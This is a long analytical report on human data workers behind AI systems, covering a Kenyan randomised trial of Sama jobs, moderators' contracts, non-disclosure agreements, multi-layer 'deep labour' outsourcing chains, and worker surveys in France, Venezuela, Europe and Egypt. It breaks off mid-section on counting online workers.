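Atkin and Schoar, two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with Sama on a randomised trial to test whether such a job makes people better off than they would otherwise have been. Comparing Sama's employees with their neighbours would not show this, because the people Sama hires may be more capable or more motivated. The trial ran from 2016 to 2020, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*.

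The 1,115 participants had all applied for Sama's free training course, which taught basic digital skills for five hours a day over ten days. The course was for people aged 18 to 35 from low-income backgrounds who had finished secondary school and spoke English. The researchers divided them at random into three groups:

- 281 people in a control group received neither training nor a referral.
- 286 received the training but could not apply for a job at Sama.
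- 548 received the training and a referral to Sama, where they still had to pass the usual interviews.

Interviewers phoned the participants about 16 months later and again about two and a half years after the start. These are Atkin and colleagues' results from the last survey. The last two columns show the difference from the control group.

| Outcome | Control group | Training only | Training and referral |
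|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings, Kenyan shillings | 13,440 | +2,033 | +4,973 |
| Unemployed | 30% | −1 point | −10 points |
| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | +0.7 | +6.0 |

People with a referral earned 37% more than the control group, mostly because they worked 22% more hours. Their average earnings divided by average hours were only about 12% higher. They also rated their lives half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10 and had more savings.

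The figures include everyone who received a referral, although only about half of them ever worked at Sama. Counting all of them preserves the random comparison, because the people who got through the interviews were not a random selection. It also means the effect on those who took a job was probably larger than 37%.

Training alone had little effect, and none of the differences in the third column is large enough to rule out chance. At the first survey, the training-only group earned slightly less than the control group by one measure. The researchers suspect that the course had raised people's hopes of a technical job, and that some turned down other work while they waited for one. The Indian labellers also found it hard to turn their experience into a better job.

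Comparing the two trained groups is the best way to isolate the effect of the job itself, but the result is less conclusive than the headline figure. At the last survey, the group with referrals earned 2,940 shillings more than the group with training only. If the referral had made no difference to earnings, a gap at least this large would still have appeared about 8% of the time. The evidence that referrals reduced unemployment and increased working hours is stronger.

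There are other reasons for caution. Sama was a partner in the trial and recruited the participants through its own channels. The first survey reached far fewer people in the referral group than in the others, though this gap had closed by the second. About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Kenya introduced pandemic restrictions in March 2020, when the control group's income fell sharply and Sama's employees could work from home. Among people interviewed before the restrictions, the gain in hours was 3.8 a week instead of 6.0, but the gain in earnings was about the same.

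The trial measures what a Sama job was worth to young people in Nairobi with few alternatives. It does not show whether Sama or its clients could have paid more, since a job can raise someone's income by a third and still pay them a small share of what their work is worth to the client. It also does not show what happened to the people who later read violent text for ChatGPT. The surveys ended more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Sama's work at the time of the trial included tagging images for clients such as Google and Walmart.

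### Short contracts at the same company

A later survey gives a much darker picture of Sama. Pidoux and colleagues include officers of the African Content Moderators Union, several of whom had worked at Sama. The union sent the questionnaire to its contacts. Of the 81 people who replied, 78 were content moderators, who decide whether users' posts break a website's rules. Eighteen of these moderators had also labelled data. Nearly all of those who gave a location were in Kenya, and Sama was the most common employer.

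Only 14 of the 63 people who answered a question about contracts had one that lasted more than a year. Fifteen had contracts of less than three months, and 14 of those worked for Sama. These short contracts are compatible with the average stay of 25 months in the trial report, because many Sama workers said that the company had renewed their contracts three times or more. A person could therefore spend two years there without knowing whether they would have a job next quarter.

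About 61% of respondents said they worked more than eight hours a day, and 72% earned $500 a month or less, compared with average earnings in Kenya of about $590. Almost as many complained of high emotional stress as of low pay. The survey cannot show how typical these results are, because the union reached people it already knew and 83% of respondents were out of work. The jobs it covers also differ from most of the work in the trial and are more distressing. But it does show that people can have a contract with a firm and still be very insecure.

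### How far the industry reaches

The same team also mapped the companies that do data work and content moderation in Africa. They used company websites and the union members' knowledge to identify 17 major firms, and found operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. The firms' clients were mostly in North America and Europe.

The map shows the industry's spread better than its size. Only ten of the 17 firms had operations in Africa at the time. Some of the others had no local office and used African workers remotely. The count probably also missed some companies, because many firms describe all their work as "call centre services", and one employee may answer customers' calls and label data on the same contract. But a large outsourcing company with an office in a country does not necessarily do AI work there.

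In China, the state has taken a more direct role. Wang and colleagues report that the government had endorsed dozens of anti-poverty programmes that brought labelling jobs to remote areas, in partnership with technology companies such as Alibaba and JD. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Annotating with care, for care* introduces Zhang Na, a labeller in a rural county in the north-west. These programmes bring work from China's own technology companies to its poorer regions, while the African firms mainly serve clients abroad. Official endorsement does not guarantee that the jobs will last or pay well, and both matter more to a worker than the number of jobs created.

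### Secrecy

Non-disclosure agreements often prevent workers at outsourcing firms from talking about their work. Miceli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), in *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 577 platform workers in nine European countries and held six discussion groups with 18 workers, 11 of whom worked for outsourcing firms in Germany or Portugal. They report that these agreements were "ubiquitous" among outsourcing workers but uncommon among the platform workers they surveyed.

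The contrast between platforms and firms may not be so sharp. Platform workers in the Spanish and British discussion groups said confidentiality agreements were very common on platforms too. The survey respondents came from Prolific, where most tasks are questionnaires for academics, who have few commercial secrets. Some people in the discussion groups had used sites that do more work for AI companies, such as Microsoft's UHRS. How much workers have to keep secret may therefore depend on the client and the task as well as on whether they work for a platform or a firm.

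Firms can enforce secrecy more strictly, however, because they control the building. Content moderators in Germany and Portugal could not take phones or notes into the room where they worked. Moderators at Telus, an outsourcing company that checks posts for Facebook's owner, Meta, could describe their work to their families only in vague terms. In 2023, Telus dismissed a man who had spoken about his job in the German parliament, alleging he had broken his agreement.

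In the African survey, 42 of 63 respondents named strict confidentiality agreements as a problem, and 52 said they feared reprisals for speaking up. This probably affects the research too, because former employees have less to lose by talking. That may be one reason so few respondents still had a job.

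## What is a deep labour platform?

A deep labour platform takes an order for data work from an AI company and fills it through other platforms, recruitment agencies and subcontractors. The worker may see the job advertised on one website, sign up on another, do the tasks on a third and collect the pay on a fourth, without learning who the final customer is. Several companies divide up what an employer would normally do, so a worker may struggle to tell which is responsible for what. Employees of an outsourcing firm at least know which company pays them and which manager to ask about a problem.

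### The name

*Deep labour* is data work organised through several layers of platforms, subcontractors and service providers between the lead firm and the worker. The name alludes to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A user sees a network's input and output but not the layers in between, which engineers call "hidden". Tubaro and colleagues first saw such labour chains in France and thought the contractors, brokers and suppliers between client and worker resembled these layers.

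The comparison with a neural network fits the flow of data well. Recordings or images go in at one end and come out corrected or labelled at the other, and the worker sees little of the companies in the middle. The comparison is weaker when it comes to how mistakes are handled. Engineers train a neural network by measuring the error in the final output and sending a correction back through every layer. A labour chain can usually pass the client's complaints about quality down to the worker, but it may have no reliable way to pass the worker's complaint about missing pay up to a company that can fix it.

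### How it differs from a marketplace

Mechanical Turk was a two-sided marketplace, where clients and workers used the same website under the same contract. Miceli and colleagues write that such platforms offer companies a standard service with little customisation and no guarantee of quality.

A deep labour platform sells the client a finished service, then finds the workers through other platforms, temp agencies or small companies, usually in countries with lower wages. Miceli and colleagues name Telus International, Appen and Pactera as major examples.

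They also describe the worker's usual route. A person answers an advertisement on a job site, which sends them to another site to complete the hiring process. They then do the tasks on a third platform, at a rate per piece or per hour, and get paid through a fourth. Deep labour is defined by this division of steps between different companies, not by the lack of a contract, since some workers have a fixed-term one. If a payment is too small, for instance, one company may hold the record of the work while another holds the money.

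The same company can operate in more than one way, as Telus does with its offices for content moderators. A marketplace can also be one link in a longer chain. A French producer of voice assistant software told Tubaro and colleagues that its customers could order custom sets of recordings. The company passed each order to a platform such as Mechanical Turk or Foule Factory, supervised the work and delivered the result. A worker who accepted such a task on Mechanical Turk would have had no obvious way to identify the customer who wanted the recordings. Some studies of Mechanical Turk may therefore have covered the last link of such chains without the researchers or the workers knowing it.

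### Five companies and one voice assistant

The clearest example comes from the French part of the study on three continents. Tubaro and colleagues describe a worker in France who checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users correctly. Companies in five other countries had a part in this job:

| Country of the company | What the company did |
|---|---|
| United States | Sold the technology and needed the checks, as the lead firm |
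| China | Ran the platform through which the lead firm obtained the work |
| Japan | Ran the website where the platform advertised the job |
| Spain | Recruited the worker as a subcontractor |
| Italy | Managed the work from day to day |

J., the transcriber who spent six months correcting the French version of a voice assistant, did the same kind of work. She may be the worker in this chain, but the published accounts do not connect the two. In the slides for a talk, *Automation, fauxtomation, and the future of work*, Casilli quotes her as saying that transcribers handled 120 to 170 recordings an hour, depending on the project, or one every 21 to 30 seconds. If a clip lasted 15 seconds, J. had 6 to 15 seconds left to compare it with the automatic transcript, correct the errors, and tag any noise or event that might explain why the assistant had misheard.

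J. knew that transcribers in other European countries were doing the same tasks in their own languages, under the same guidelines. Someone high up in the chain must have set those guidelines, most likely the lead firm, since it needed comparable results from every country.

### Who sets the pay, who can dismiss, and who answers a complaint?

On Mechanical Turk, these questions had fairly simple answers. The requester set the reward and decided whether to pay it, Amazon could close a worker's account, and workers could complain to either, though often without success. Tubaro and colleagues do not report which of the five companies held these powers over the voice assistant worker, but how the companies divided the tasks gives some clues.

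The lead firm probably did not set the worker's pay directly. It did, however, agree a price with the platform, and everyone further down had to be paid out of that price. Suppose the lead firm pays *P* for a piece of work and each intermediary keeps a share *c* of whatever it receives. With *n* intermediaries in a row, the worker gets:

worker's pay = *P* × (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂) × … × (1 − *c*ₙ)

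Amazon's basic commission was 20% on top of the reward, so a worker received 83 cents of every dollar the requester spent. If four intermediaries in a row each kept the same share of what they received, the worker would get only 48 cents.

These shares are invented, and real chains are less regular. The Japanese website may have charged a flat fee for its advertisement, and the Spanish recruiter may have received one payment per person. Intermediaries also spend some of the remaining money on recruiting, training and supervising people, which a requester on Mechanical Turk had to do itself or go without. The formula still shows why workers cannot tell from their own wages how well a client pays. A lead firm could pay well while the person at the bottom of the chain earns little.

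Several companies could have ended the job. The manager in Italy saw the work every day and could presumably report anyone who was too slow. The platform could remove a worker's access. The lead firm could stop the whole project without knowing any of the workers' names, and everyone on it would lose their work, however good their results were.

A worker with a complaint would naturally turn to the manager in Italy, who might be able to explain a guideline but might have no power over pay or access to the platform. The worker would then depend on one company's willingness to pursue the matter with another. Miceli and colleagues found that European data workers commonly complained that they had little direct contact with clients and platforms, and that withheld payments were hard to challenge. Their study covered simple marketplaces as well as outsourcing firms, so it does not prove that long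 chains cause these problems. Mechanical Turk workers had the same complaints with only one company between them and the client.

### Who owns the platforms?

Two terms from sociology describe these relationships. An *arm's-length tie* is a commercial transaction between parties with no lasting relationship, such as most deals on Mechanical Turk. An *embedded tie* is a commercial relationship based on trust, repeated contact and shared information, such as a French company's long-term contract with a supplier in Madagascar. Researchers usually study embeddedness by asking who knows whom. Paola Tubaro's *Disembedded or Deeply Embedded?* (2021) extends the idea to economic networks and examines which companies own or control others.

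It uses multi-level network analysis. A network consists of points and the lines that connect them. In a network with two levels, workers can be the points on one level and companies the points on the other. Lines between workers may stand for friendship or family ties, and lines between companies for ownership or control. Lines between the levels link workers to the companies they work for.

Platforms that seem separate can have the same owner. Appen, for example, bought two other large platforms, Leapforce and Figure Eight. A worker with accounts on all three might think they had three independent sources of work. Someone who left Figure Eight after a dispute and signed up with Appen would be dealing with the same owner again. Researchers who asked workers only which websites they used would miss this shared ownership.

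Tubaro uses the term "disembeddedness" for cases where a platform is only an intermediary in a market, so economic ties are thin and workers are left to fend for themselves. If the platform is instead part of a complex structure of outsourcing between companies, she describes these ties as surrounding the worker in a "deep embeddedness", which brings tighter constraints but also higher rewards.

So a longer chain does not have to mean lower pay, though the formula alone might suggest it. A client that wants trained and supervised workers may pay a higher price at the start, and some of that money may reach the worker even after four companies have taken a share. But that price is higher only in comparison with a marketplace, where pay was often very low. A worker can also be deep inside a network of companies without having a close relationship with any of them, since the trust may exist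 only between the businesses.

In their later study, Tubaro and colleagues place deep labour platforms between marketplaces and firms because these platforms train, monitor and support workers, as a firm would, but generally do not employ them. A manager followed the voice assistant worker's work daily, but as far as the account shows, the worker had no contact with the company whose product they were improving.

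### From general marketplaces to full-service suppliers

Deep labour became more common partly because clients wanted more than Mechanical Turk offered. *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data* (Schmidt, 2019) describes this change in the market for self-driving cars. From 2017, car and technology companies needed huge numbers of street scenes labelled very precisely. Assigning every pixel of one image to a category could take a person up to two hours, and a careless label might cause a car to misread the road.

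New suppliers such as Mighty AI, Hive, Playment and Scale took over the recruiting, training and checking that a general marketplace left to its clients, and promised that more than 99% of the labels would be correct. To keep that promise, they selected and trained workers in advance, built their own labelling software that guided and controlled them, and added several rounds of checks. Five of the new suppliers had raised $55 million from investors within four years, and most claimed to have several hundred thousand workers each. Mighty AI and Playment had started by imitating Mechanical Turk, and the new companies sometimes called such sites "legacy crowdsourcing".

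The suppliers usually had what Schmidt calls "two faces", one for clients and one for workers. Mighty AI's clients visited a website about artificial intelligence, while its workers used a site called Spare5, which advertised easy money for small tasks. Hive recruited its workers through Hive Work, and Scale through Remotasks.

Schmidt argues that this arrangement was in some ways better for workers. They dealt with one company and one set of tools instead of many requesters, and the platform paid them reliably. But workers on Spare5 or Remotasks had no requester to look up, so they couldn't rely on reviews like Turkopticon's, which rated the requester who had posted a task.

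The evidence is stronger on how the suppliers organised and advertised themselves than on how they treated workers. Schmidt logged in to some platforms as a worker, followed their forums and web traffic, and interviewed six chief executives and five workers. All five workers came from Spare5, whose owner had been the most open to the research, so their experience may not be typical.

A full-service supplier becomes part of a deep labour chain only when it passes some of the work on to other companies. If it labels the images with its own employees, it is an outsourcing firm. If it uses only its own pool of contractors, it is the one company between client and worker, as Amazon was on Mechanical Turk, although it does far more of the managing. Schmidt reports that the new companies did use several layers of outsourcing. His later chapter, *The Planetary Stacking Order of Multilayered Crowd-AI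 Systems*, describes the result as a stack that is "layered" and also "siloed", meaning that its parts are closed off from one another.

In 2018, general marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Clickworker still accepted all kinds of tasks, and some car companies continued to use sites like these.

### Checking search engines and assistants

Workers do one form of this work on Raterhub, which Google has run since 2007, according to *The myth of automation*, an article by Arets based on an interview with Antonio Casilli. They check search results, and Google uses their judgements to improve its search engine.

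In *relevance scoring*, a rater looks at a search query and a result, and judges how well the result answers the query. If the search was for "jaguar speed", a page about the animal might be right, or useless if the person meant the car. Raters also judge the answers of voice assistants. Relevance scoring is a form of verification because the system is already in use, and the work is ongoing because people keep searching for new things.

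A rater can also do very different work for the same kind of client. A woman whom Tubaro and colleagues call A. scored search results and also moderated violent content. After the terrorist attacks of 2015 and 2016, she spent 30 hours a week for several weeks checking videos she called "monstrous", because clients "were panicking". She said she had found ways to keep the work from affecting her.

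Clickworker is one of the outside suppliers that provide workers for Microsoft's platform, UHRS. A person who joins Clickworker may therefore work on Microsoft's own system without having a contract with Microsoft. This fits the definition of deep labour, although the chain is shorter than the one behind the voice assistant. Here the client owns the platform, whereas at Scale or Mighty AI the supplier owned the site and the client was hidden.

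Most users of voice assistants knew nothing about this work until 2019, when press reports revealed that people were listening to recordings. Critics said the companies had not told users clearly enough. Google, Apple and Facebook said they would pause the practice, while Microsoft decided to continue and rewrote its privacy policy to disclose it, according to Fortune's *Microsoft Will Continue Letting Workers Listen to Skype, Cortana Recordings* (2019). The dispute was about users' privacy, but a pause also affects the transcribers, because a manager three companies away from the lead firm has no work to hand out if the recordings stop coming.

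American workers are part of such chains too. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity studied data workers in the United States because most research on outsourced AI work had been about poorer countries. They describe a supply chain that is "highly opaque and fissured", meaning that many separate companies share work that one employer might once have organised.

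### The people who train language models

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, may need people to write example answers, choose the better of two replies, or set out the steps of a solution so that the model can learn to reason in a similar way. Judging a legal argument or a proof takes special training, unlike naming the objects in a photograph, so the companies that supply these workers have increasingly looked for graduates and professionals. Three of the best-known suppliers are the American companies Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor.

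Scale has recruited people for this work through Remotasks and a newer site called Outlier. Surge AI also uses a separately named site, DataAnnotation, to sign up workers. Mercor began as a recruitment service that used AI to interview applicants, and then started to supply experts to AI developers.

For *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 data labellers in Latin America, many of them women, between May and August 2025. They named Remotasks, Outlier, Appen and Telus among the platforms they used. The survey is small, and Mushro found participants through workers' online groups and people they knew. She is affiliated with Sapien AI, another company that sells labelled data, so she is writing partly about its competitors. Some of the percentages cannot be shares of 30 people, which suggests that not everyone answered every question.

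Workers accepted by a deep labour platform are not guaranteed any work. Mushro describes María, a mother in Caracas who logged in to Remotasks at four in the morning because the tasks might be gone if she was 15 minutes late. Mushro also cites an investigation of Mindrift, which advertised many openings for "tutors" and "trainers" in South Africa. Workers there called the experience "one big waiting game". She says Mercor advertises similar "jobs", but gives no figures on how many of its applicants get work.

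**Pay.** Half of those who answered said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. This seems to contradict Schmidt's finding that the new suppliers paid reliably, but the two are hard to compare. Mushro's respondents used a wider range of platforms seven years later, and "infrequently" could mean either that they had little work or that they did work and received nothing. María's pay depended on how reviewers judged her labels, so, like a Mechanical Turk worker waiting for a requester's decision, she could finish hours of work without earning anything.

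Pay also varied with the worker's country and qualifications. Mushro writes that Spanish speakers from Spain could earn more than three times as much for recordings as speakers from Latin America. Platforms reserved better-paid tasks, such as three-dimensional mapping and step-by-step reasoning, for people with certain credentials or connections to a company. Her survey does not give hourly rates, and it has no separate results for Outlier, Surge AI or Mercor, so it cannot show how much experts earn from training language models or whether the gap between their pay and other workers' pay has widened.

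The software that distributes tasks can also record how quickly and accurately each person works. Miceli and colleagues report that companies continuously monitored data workers' online activity to protect confidential information and assess performance. Suppliers have a strong reason to do this because they promise accurate work. A requester on Mechanical Turk could judge a worker only on its own tasks, but a full-service supplier can keep one record of a worker across all its clients' projects.

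When a project ends, an employee can expect to be told, but a contractor on a platform may only notice that no new tasks appear. The contractor may not know whether the client has finished, the supplier has moved the work to a cheaper country, or the platform has shut them out because of a bad review. Mushro also writes, citing another author, that AI developers laid off large numbers of annotators who were organising for better conditions. Her own survey did not test this accusation.

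How well these companies fit the definition depends on how many separate firms stand between the worker and the AI developer. Mushro calls Remotasks a subsidiary of Scale in one place and describes Remotasks and Outlier as outside vendors in another. If Scale owns both sites and uses only their workers, it is a single supplier with several names, and resembles a managed marketplace more than a long chain. The same is true of Surge AI and DataAnnotation. Mercor looks more like a staffing agency, and its fit depends on what happens after it chooses someone. If that person signs up with Mercor but works on another company's platform, under a manager from a third company, the arrangement is very close to the voice assistant chain. If Mercor does everything itself, it is the only company between the expert and the AI developer.

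All three companies hide at least part of the client's side from the worker, which is probably the feature they share most clearly with deep labour. But secrecy alone does not make a chain deep, since a single outsourcing firm can also hide its client's name.

### Why surveys miss these chains

A researcher could try to trace a chain by asking workers whom they work for, but Schmidt found that many can name only the platform. He also tried to learn which car companies used which platforms, but got no official confirmation because suppliers had signed strict non-disclosure agreements. The street scenes that workers labelled in 2018 gave some indication of who the clients were, since many came from the area around the headquarters of car manufacturers in southern Germany.

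Some chains begin with a client that neither the platform nor its workers would be likely to mention. Under a programme called Project Maven, Google had a contract with the US Department of Defense to develop software to sort through drone video. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that Google hired Figure Eight for the labelling, and that people on Figure Eight's platform marked buildings, humans and vehicles in images. In a survey, these workers could have described the task accurately without being able to say that it was for the military.

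Asking businesses does not solve the problem either. Small and medium-sized companies in France (3,323) and Germany (786) answered questions about data work platforms in 2021. Three in five of the French companies and three in four of the German ones had heard of such platforms, but fewer than one in five in France and about one in ten in Germany used them. Miceli and colleagues point out that these figures cover only companies that signed up to a platform or hired an outsourcing firm themselves. A shop that buys a finished AI product may depend on data workers through its supplier, yet would truthfully report that it uses no platform.

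Counting accounts creates the opposite problem, because one person may have several. In the survey of 577 European platform workers by Miceli and colleagues, 59% relied on a single platform, while the other 41% used an average of 3.42. For every 100 workers, the platforms would therefore have:

59 × 1 + 41 × 3.42 ≈ 199 accounts

Adding up the platforms' lists of workers would make this workforce look twice as large as it is. That ratio comes from a survey of participants recruited on Prolific, so it may be different elsewhere. In a deep labour chain, even a single job can produce several accounts, because the worker may register separately with a hiring site, a task platform and a payment service.

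Researchers who post a questionnaire as a paid task reach people who are looking for tasks on that site. A transcriber who has steady work through a Spanish recruiter and an Italian manager has little reason to be there. If she sees the questionnaire, she may answer only about the small jobs she does on that site, especially if the contract for her main work forbids her to discuss it.

A better questionnaire would ask people separately who advertised their last job, who signed them up, whose software they used, who checked the work and who sent the money. Workers can usually answer these questions even when they have never heard the client's name. Their answers would show how many companies they dealt with directly. To identify the client and find out how much of the payment each company keeps, researchers would need the contracts between the companies.

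## Who works on other marketplaces, and how many data workers are there?

Workers on marketplaces other than Mechanical Turk differ greatly between countries. Most workers on a French platform were women, who usually used it to supplement other income. Most of the Venezuelans on two international sites were young men who lived on what they earned there. Nobody knows how many people do data work worldwide. The World Bank's much-cited range of 154 million to 435 million includes everyone who finds work online, even freelance designers and programmers, but leaves out the staff of outsourcing firms.

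Much of the evidence comes from DiPLab, a research group that Paola Tubaro and Antonio Casilli co-founded. Its members have put similar questionnaires to marketplace workers in several countries:

| Where | When | Recruited through | Completed | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2018 | Foule Factory | 908 | 56% |
| Venezuela | 2020–22 | Microworkers, Clickworker | 283 | About a third |
| Brazil | 2023 | Microworkers | 477 | Almost two-thirds |
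| Nine European countries | 2024 | Prolific | 577 | 41% |
| Egypt | 2024 | Microworkers, Clickworker | 639 | 24% |

People who did not use these sites, or did not log in while the questionnaire was open, could not answer it. Miceli and colleagues point out that people who are constantly looking for tasks take up new ones first, so a questionnaire that closes quickly will mostly reach them. The French questionnaire took several weeks to fill and therefore reached more of the occasional users.

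### France: extra income, earned alone

Foule Factory opened in 2014 as a French equivalent of Mechanical Turk. It accepted only workers who lived in France, and most of its clients were French. It later moved from an open marketplace towards a managed service, in which the platform organises the work for the client. Workers now use a separate site called Yappers.club, while a sister company, Wirk, sells AI services to businesses.

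Over two-thirds of the workers did data tasks alongside another job, and women's other jobs were more often part-time. *Counting 'micro-workers'* (Tubaro, Le Ludec and Casilli, 2020) describes a nurse who spent all her breaks on quick tasks, and an administrative secretary who gave up soon after registering but came back when the platform sent her a reminder. Another woman worked hard on the site whenever she was unemployed, because she preferred to "do this rather than nothing".

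More than one in five workers on French platforms lived below the poverty line, although the platforms advertised the work as a leisurely way to earn extra money. Casilli and colleagues argue that mothers needed more data work because their part-time jobs paid too little, but had less time to search for the better tasks because of childcare.

Most of the French workers worked from home and often had no contact with other workers, clients or the platform. Among the four countries Casilli and colleagues compared, France had the most isolated workers, who were also the least likely to help one another through online groups. Tubaro and colleagues think low pay was part of the reason, since it gave people little incentive to spend time learning the work or sharing information. This explanation is plausible for people with another income, but Mechanical Turk workers were also badly paid and still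 built busy forums. The French questionnaire covered only one national platform, so it is weak evidence about French people who mainly use international sites.

### Venezuela: educated workers and the cheapest tasks

Many Venezuelans had the skills for online work before there was much demand for those skills. Under Hugo Chávez, president from 1999 to 2013, the government distributed computers to young people and ran digital literacy campaigns. From the mid-2010s, unstable oil prices, political turmoil and sanctions pushed the country into a deep crisis. The currency collapsed, and wages in bolivars no longer covered even staple foods. International platforms paid in hard currency, so even badly paid online work could pay more than a local job.

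Over half of the Venezuelans who answered the questionnaire had a university degree, often in engineering or computing, and 70% were under 35. Platforms were the main source of income for three-quarters of respondents. Many worked full-time and started very early in the morning to match the business hours of their clients, mostly in the United States.

Despite their education, they often did the simplest work available. Some of it was "click-farm" work, which meant liking, sharing or reviewing posts for a client who wanted to look popular. They also solved captchas, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from automated programs. This usually paid between $0.50 and $1.50 per thousand captchas, so a worker who takes ten seconds on each one earns between 18 and 54 cents an hour. The buyer may be an attacker who needs people to get past a website's defences before sending in bots.

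A set of selfies for training face recognition paid $3 to $5, as much as solving several thousand captchas. But workers worried about how else their pictures might be used, and they could not take them back. Tubaro and colleagues argue that local conditions pushed Venezuelans into accepting these risks.

Power cuts, slow connections and old computers kept Venezuelan workers out of tasks that needed a faster machine, and made mistakes more likely in the tasks they could do. Where clients can refuse to pay for poor work, an unreliable electricity supply therefore lowers workers' pay.

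It also damaged the reputation of Venezuelan workers as a group. When the researchers held their interviews, one platform had temporarily limited Venezuelans to a combined 10% of the tasks in international projects, and anyone who submitted too slowly got nothing. The platform wanted to keep the pool of workers diverse and to control quality. A diverse pool makes sense for a collection of faces or voices, which would be less useful if most of them came from one country. But using the quota to control quality punished careful workers for their nationality. Tubaro and colleagues attribute the quality problems to bad infrastructure, and the quota made a slow connection an even bigger handicap.

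Some workers wrote scripts to get around the quota or hid their location with a virtual private network. These tricks could break the platform's rules, and workers who were caught might lose their accounts and the money in them. Many workers also believed they were paid less than Colombians for the same tasks, but the researchers report this only as a belief.

Because of financial restrictions, Venezuelan workers had to pass their earnings through several intermediaries, including payment companies, individual brokers and black-market dealers, to convert them into local currency. Some used cryptocurrency. Each step could involve a fee and a risk of loss, so a study that records only what the platform pays will overstate what these workers can spend.

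Unlike French workers, Venezuelans often did this work with relatives, friends and neighbours. They exchanged advice on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram, and enthusiastically shared scripts and shortcuts even though they were competing for the same tasks. An 18-year-old who had founded a group for Microworkers users wanted to help newcomers and get help himself. Mechanical Turk workers in India helped each other in similar ways, and in both countries workers had to solve problems that the platform had left to them.

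Who works on a site depends partly on the country's economy. Researchers recruited workers on Microworkers in both Venezuela and Brazil, but among the Brazilians, almost two-thirds were women and only about a third relied solely on platforms for their income. The crisis in Venezuela had affected nearly everyone, while Brazil's economy was in better shape and data work there mostly attracted people whom the job market had left out, such as mothers and people with irregular careers.

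The Venezuelan sample is small, and it leaves out people on sites that specialise in captchas or click-farm work. It probably also leaves out some people with the worst internet connections, who would have struggled to complete a long online questionnaire.

### Nine European countries: students and people born abroad

The European workers whom Miceli and colleagues surveyed on Prolific in 2024 earned a median of €20 to €25 a month from platforms, and three-quarters earned less than €50. A few earned up to €2,000, which raised the average to between €64 and €70. The questionnaire paid about €6.34 for roughly 24 minutes, which was at least a quarter of the median monthly platform income.

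These figures are low mainly because people did so little of this work. In the month before the survey, 56% had done ten tasks or fewer. Hourly pay was not as low. Workers in the Spanish discussion groups estimated that they averaged €7 to €9 an hour, close to Spain's minimum wage of €8.28, although many tasks paid much less. A man who had used platforms in Africa before moving to Scotland to study found that they paid about as badly in Scotland, where his living costs were much higher.

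Platforms were the main source of income for 17% of respondents. About 15% were unemployed, more than twice the rate in the euro area, and a quarter said they did the work mainly because they had no other job. The most common reason was being able to choose their hours. Miceli and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that workers are comfortable, since someone with irregular shifts and low pay also needs flexible hours.

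Students made up 37% of the respondents, compared with 10% in the French survey of 2018 and 27% in a survey of workers in Spain from 2020 to 2022. The difference may come from the platform rather than from a change over time, because students are especially likely to hear about Prolific's academic questionnaires.

Twenty-one percent of respondents were born outside the country where they lived, compared with just under 10% in the earlier French survey. This is surprising because researchers had thought that migrants doing platform work in Europe were mostly in jobs such as delivery and driving. Miceli and colleagues suggest that migrants may use online platforms much more than previously thought, but they say the finding needs confirmation.

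The way Prolific selected people could have raised the share of migrants. The researchers asked for equal numbers of speakers of six languages, one of which was English. Ireland was the only mainly English-speaking country among the nine, and 2% of respondents lived there, yet English was the first language of 10%. Many of the native English speakers outside Ireland had probably migrated. The language quota is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the survey in Spain also found many migrants, but it makes the 21% a poor estimate for European data workers in general.

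The same quota makes it hard to compare countries. A third of the respondents lived in Portugal, which Miceli and colleagues take as support for an earlier finding that data work is unusually common there. But a quota of equal numbers of Portuguese and German speakers would produce many respondents from Portugal even if data work were no more common there than in Germany.

The survey left out some countries where that earlier study had found a lot of data work, including Croatia, Latvia and Bulgaria, because the researchers did not speak the languages. Most batches of the questionnaire filled up within a couple of hours, so frequent users were probably over-represented. If so, the typical person with a Prolific account earned even less than €20 a month.

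### Egypt: needing the money and waiting for it

*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports that three-quarters of the workers surveyed needed platform income to pay their bills. Respondents earned an average of $58.76 a month on platforms, while the minimum wage was about $147.

The comparison makes the pay look worse than it was, because respondents spent only 12.3 hours a week on platforms. They earned about $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the report's figure of $1.01 for the average Egyptian. At that rate, a 40-hour week would pay around $211 a month, well above the minimum wage, but that much work was hard to find. Many respondents checked for new tasks more than once a day (51% of women and 38% of men), and many had earnings that swung sharply from month to month. In the month before the survey, nearly half earned less than $30.

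Raymond and colleagues also compare the $1.22 with an average of $4.43 from the ILO's 2018 report. That figure was the worldwide average for paid time only, not the rate for developing countries as they describe it, so the comparison does not show whether pay in Egypt has risen or fallen.

Many of these marketplace users also worked through long chains of intermediaries. More respondents had used Microsoft's UHRS than any other site, even though the researchers recruited on Microworkers and Clickworker. One worker who had joined UHRS through Clickworker said that UHRS paid Clickworker, which held the money for 39 days before sending it to PayPal. The worker then had to wait until the start of the next month to move it to a card. Another 120 respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their earnings into Egypt.

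In group discussions, some workers wondered whether they should hide their degrees to improve their chances of getting tasks. One had started a group for UHRS workers and now ran about 20 such groups. Another recalled that people who complained together about a pay cut had been banned from the platform. These accounts may help explain why workers prefer to organise on WhatsApp or Facebook, where the platform has less control, but only 26 people took part in the discussions.

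Three-quarters of the Egyptian marketplace workers were men, but some outsourcing firms in Cairo hired mostly young women. A researcher who surveyed only marketplaces could conclude that Egyptian women rarely do data work. Raymond and colleagues suggest that worries about online safety, weak legal protection and cultural constraints may keep women off the platforms. An office job may avoid some of these problems.

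The questionnaire was also long, with 133 questions that took about half an hour. More than 300 people started it but didn't complete it, and they may have had less time or worse connections than those who finished.

### 163 million accounts

Surveys like these describe workers but do not count them. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How many online workers are there in the world?*, tried to count everyone who finds paid work through a platform and delivers it over the internet. They listed 351 platforms and found the number of registered accounts for 162 of them, 140 million in total. For the rest, they trained a program to predict the number from each website's popularity, which added another 23 million.

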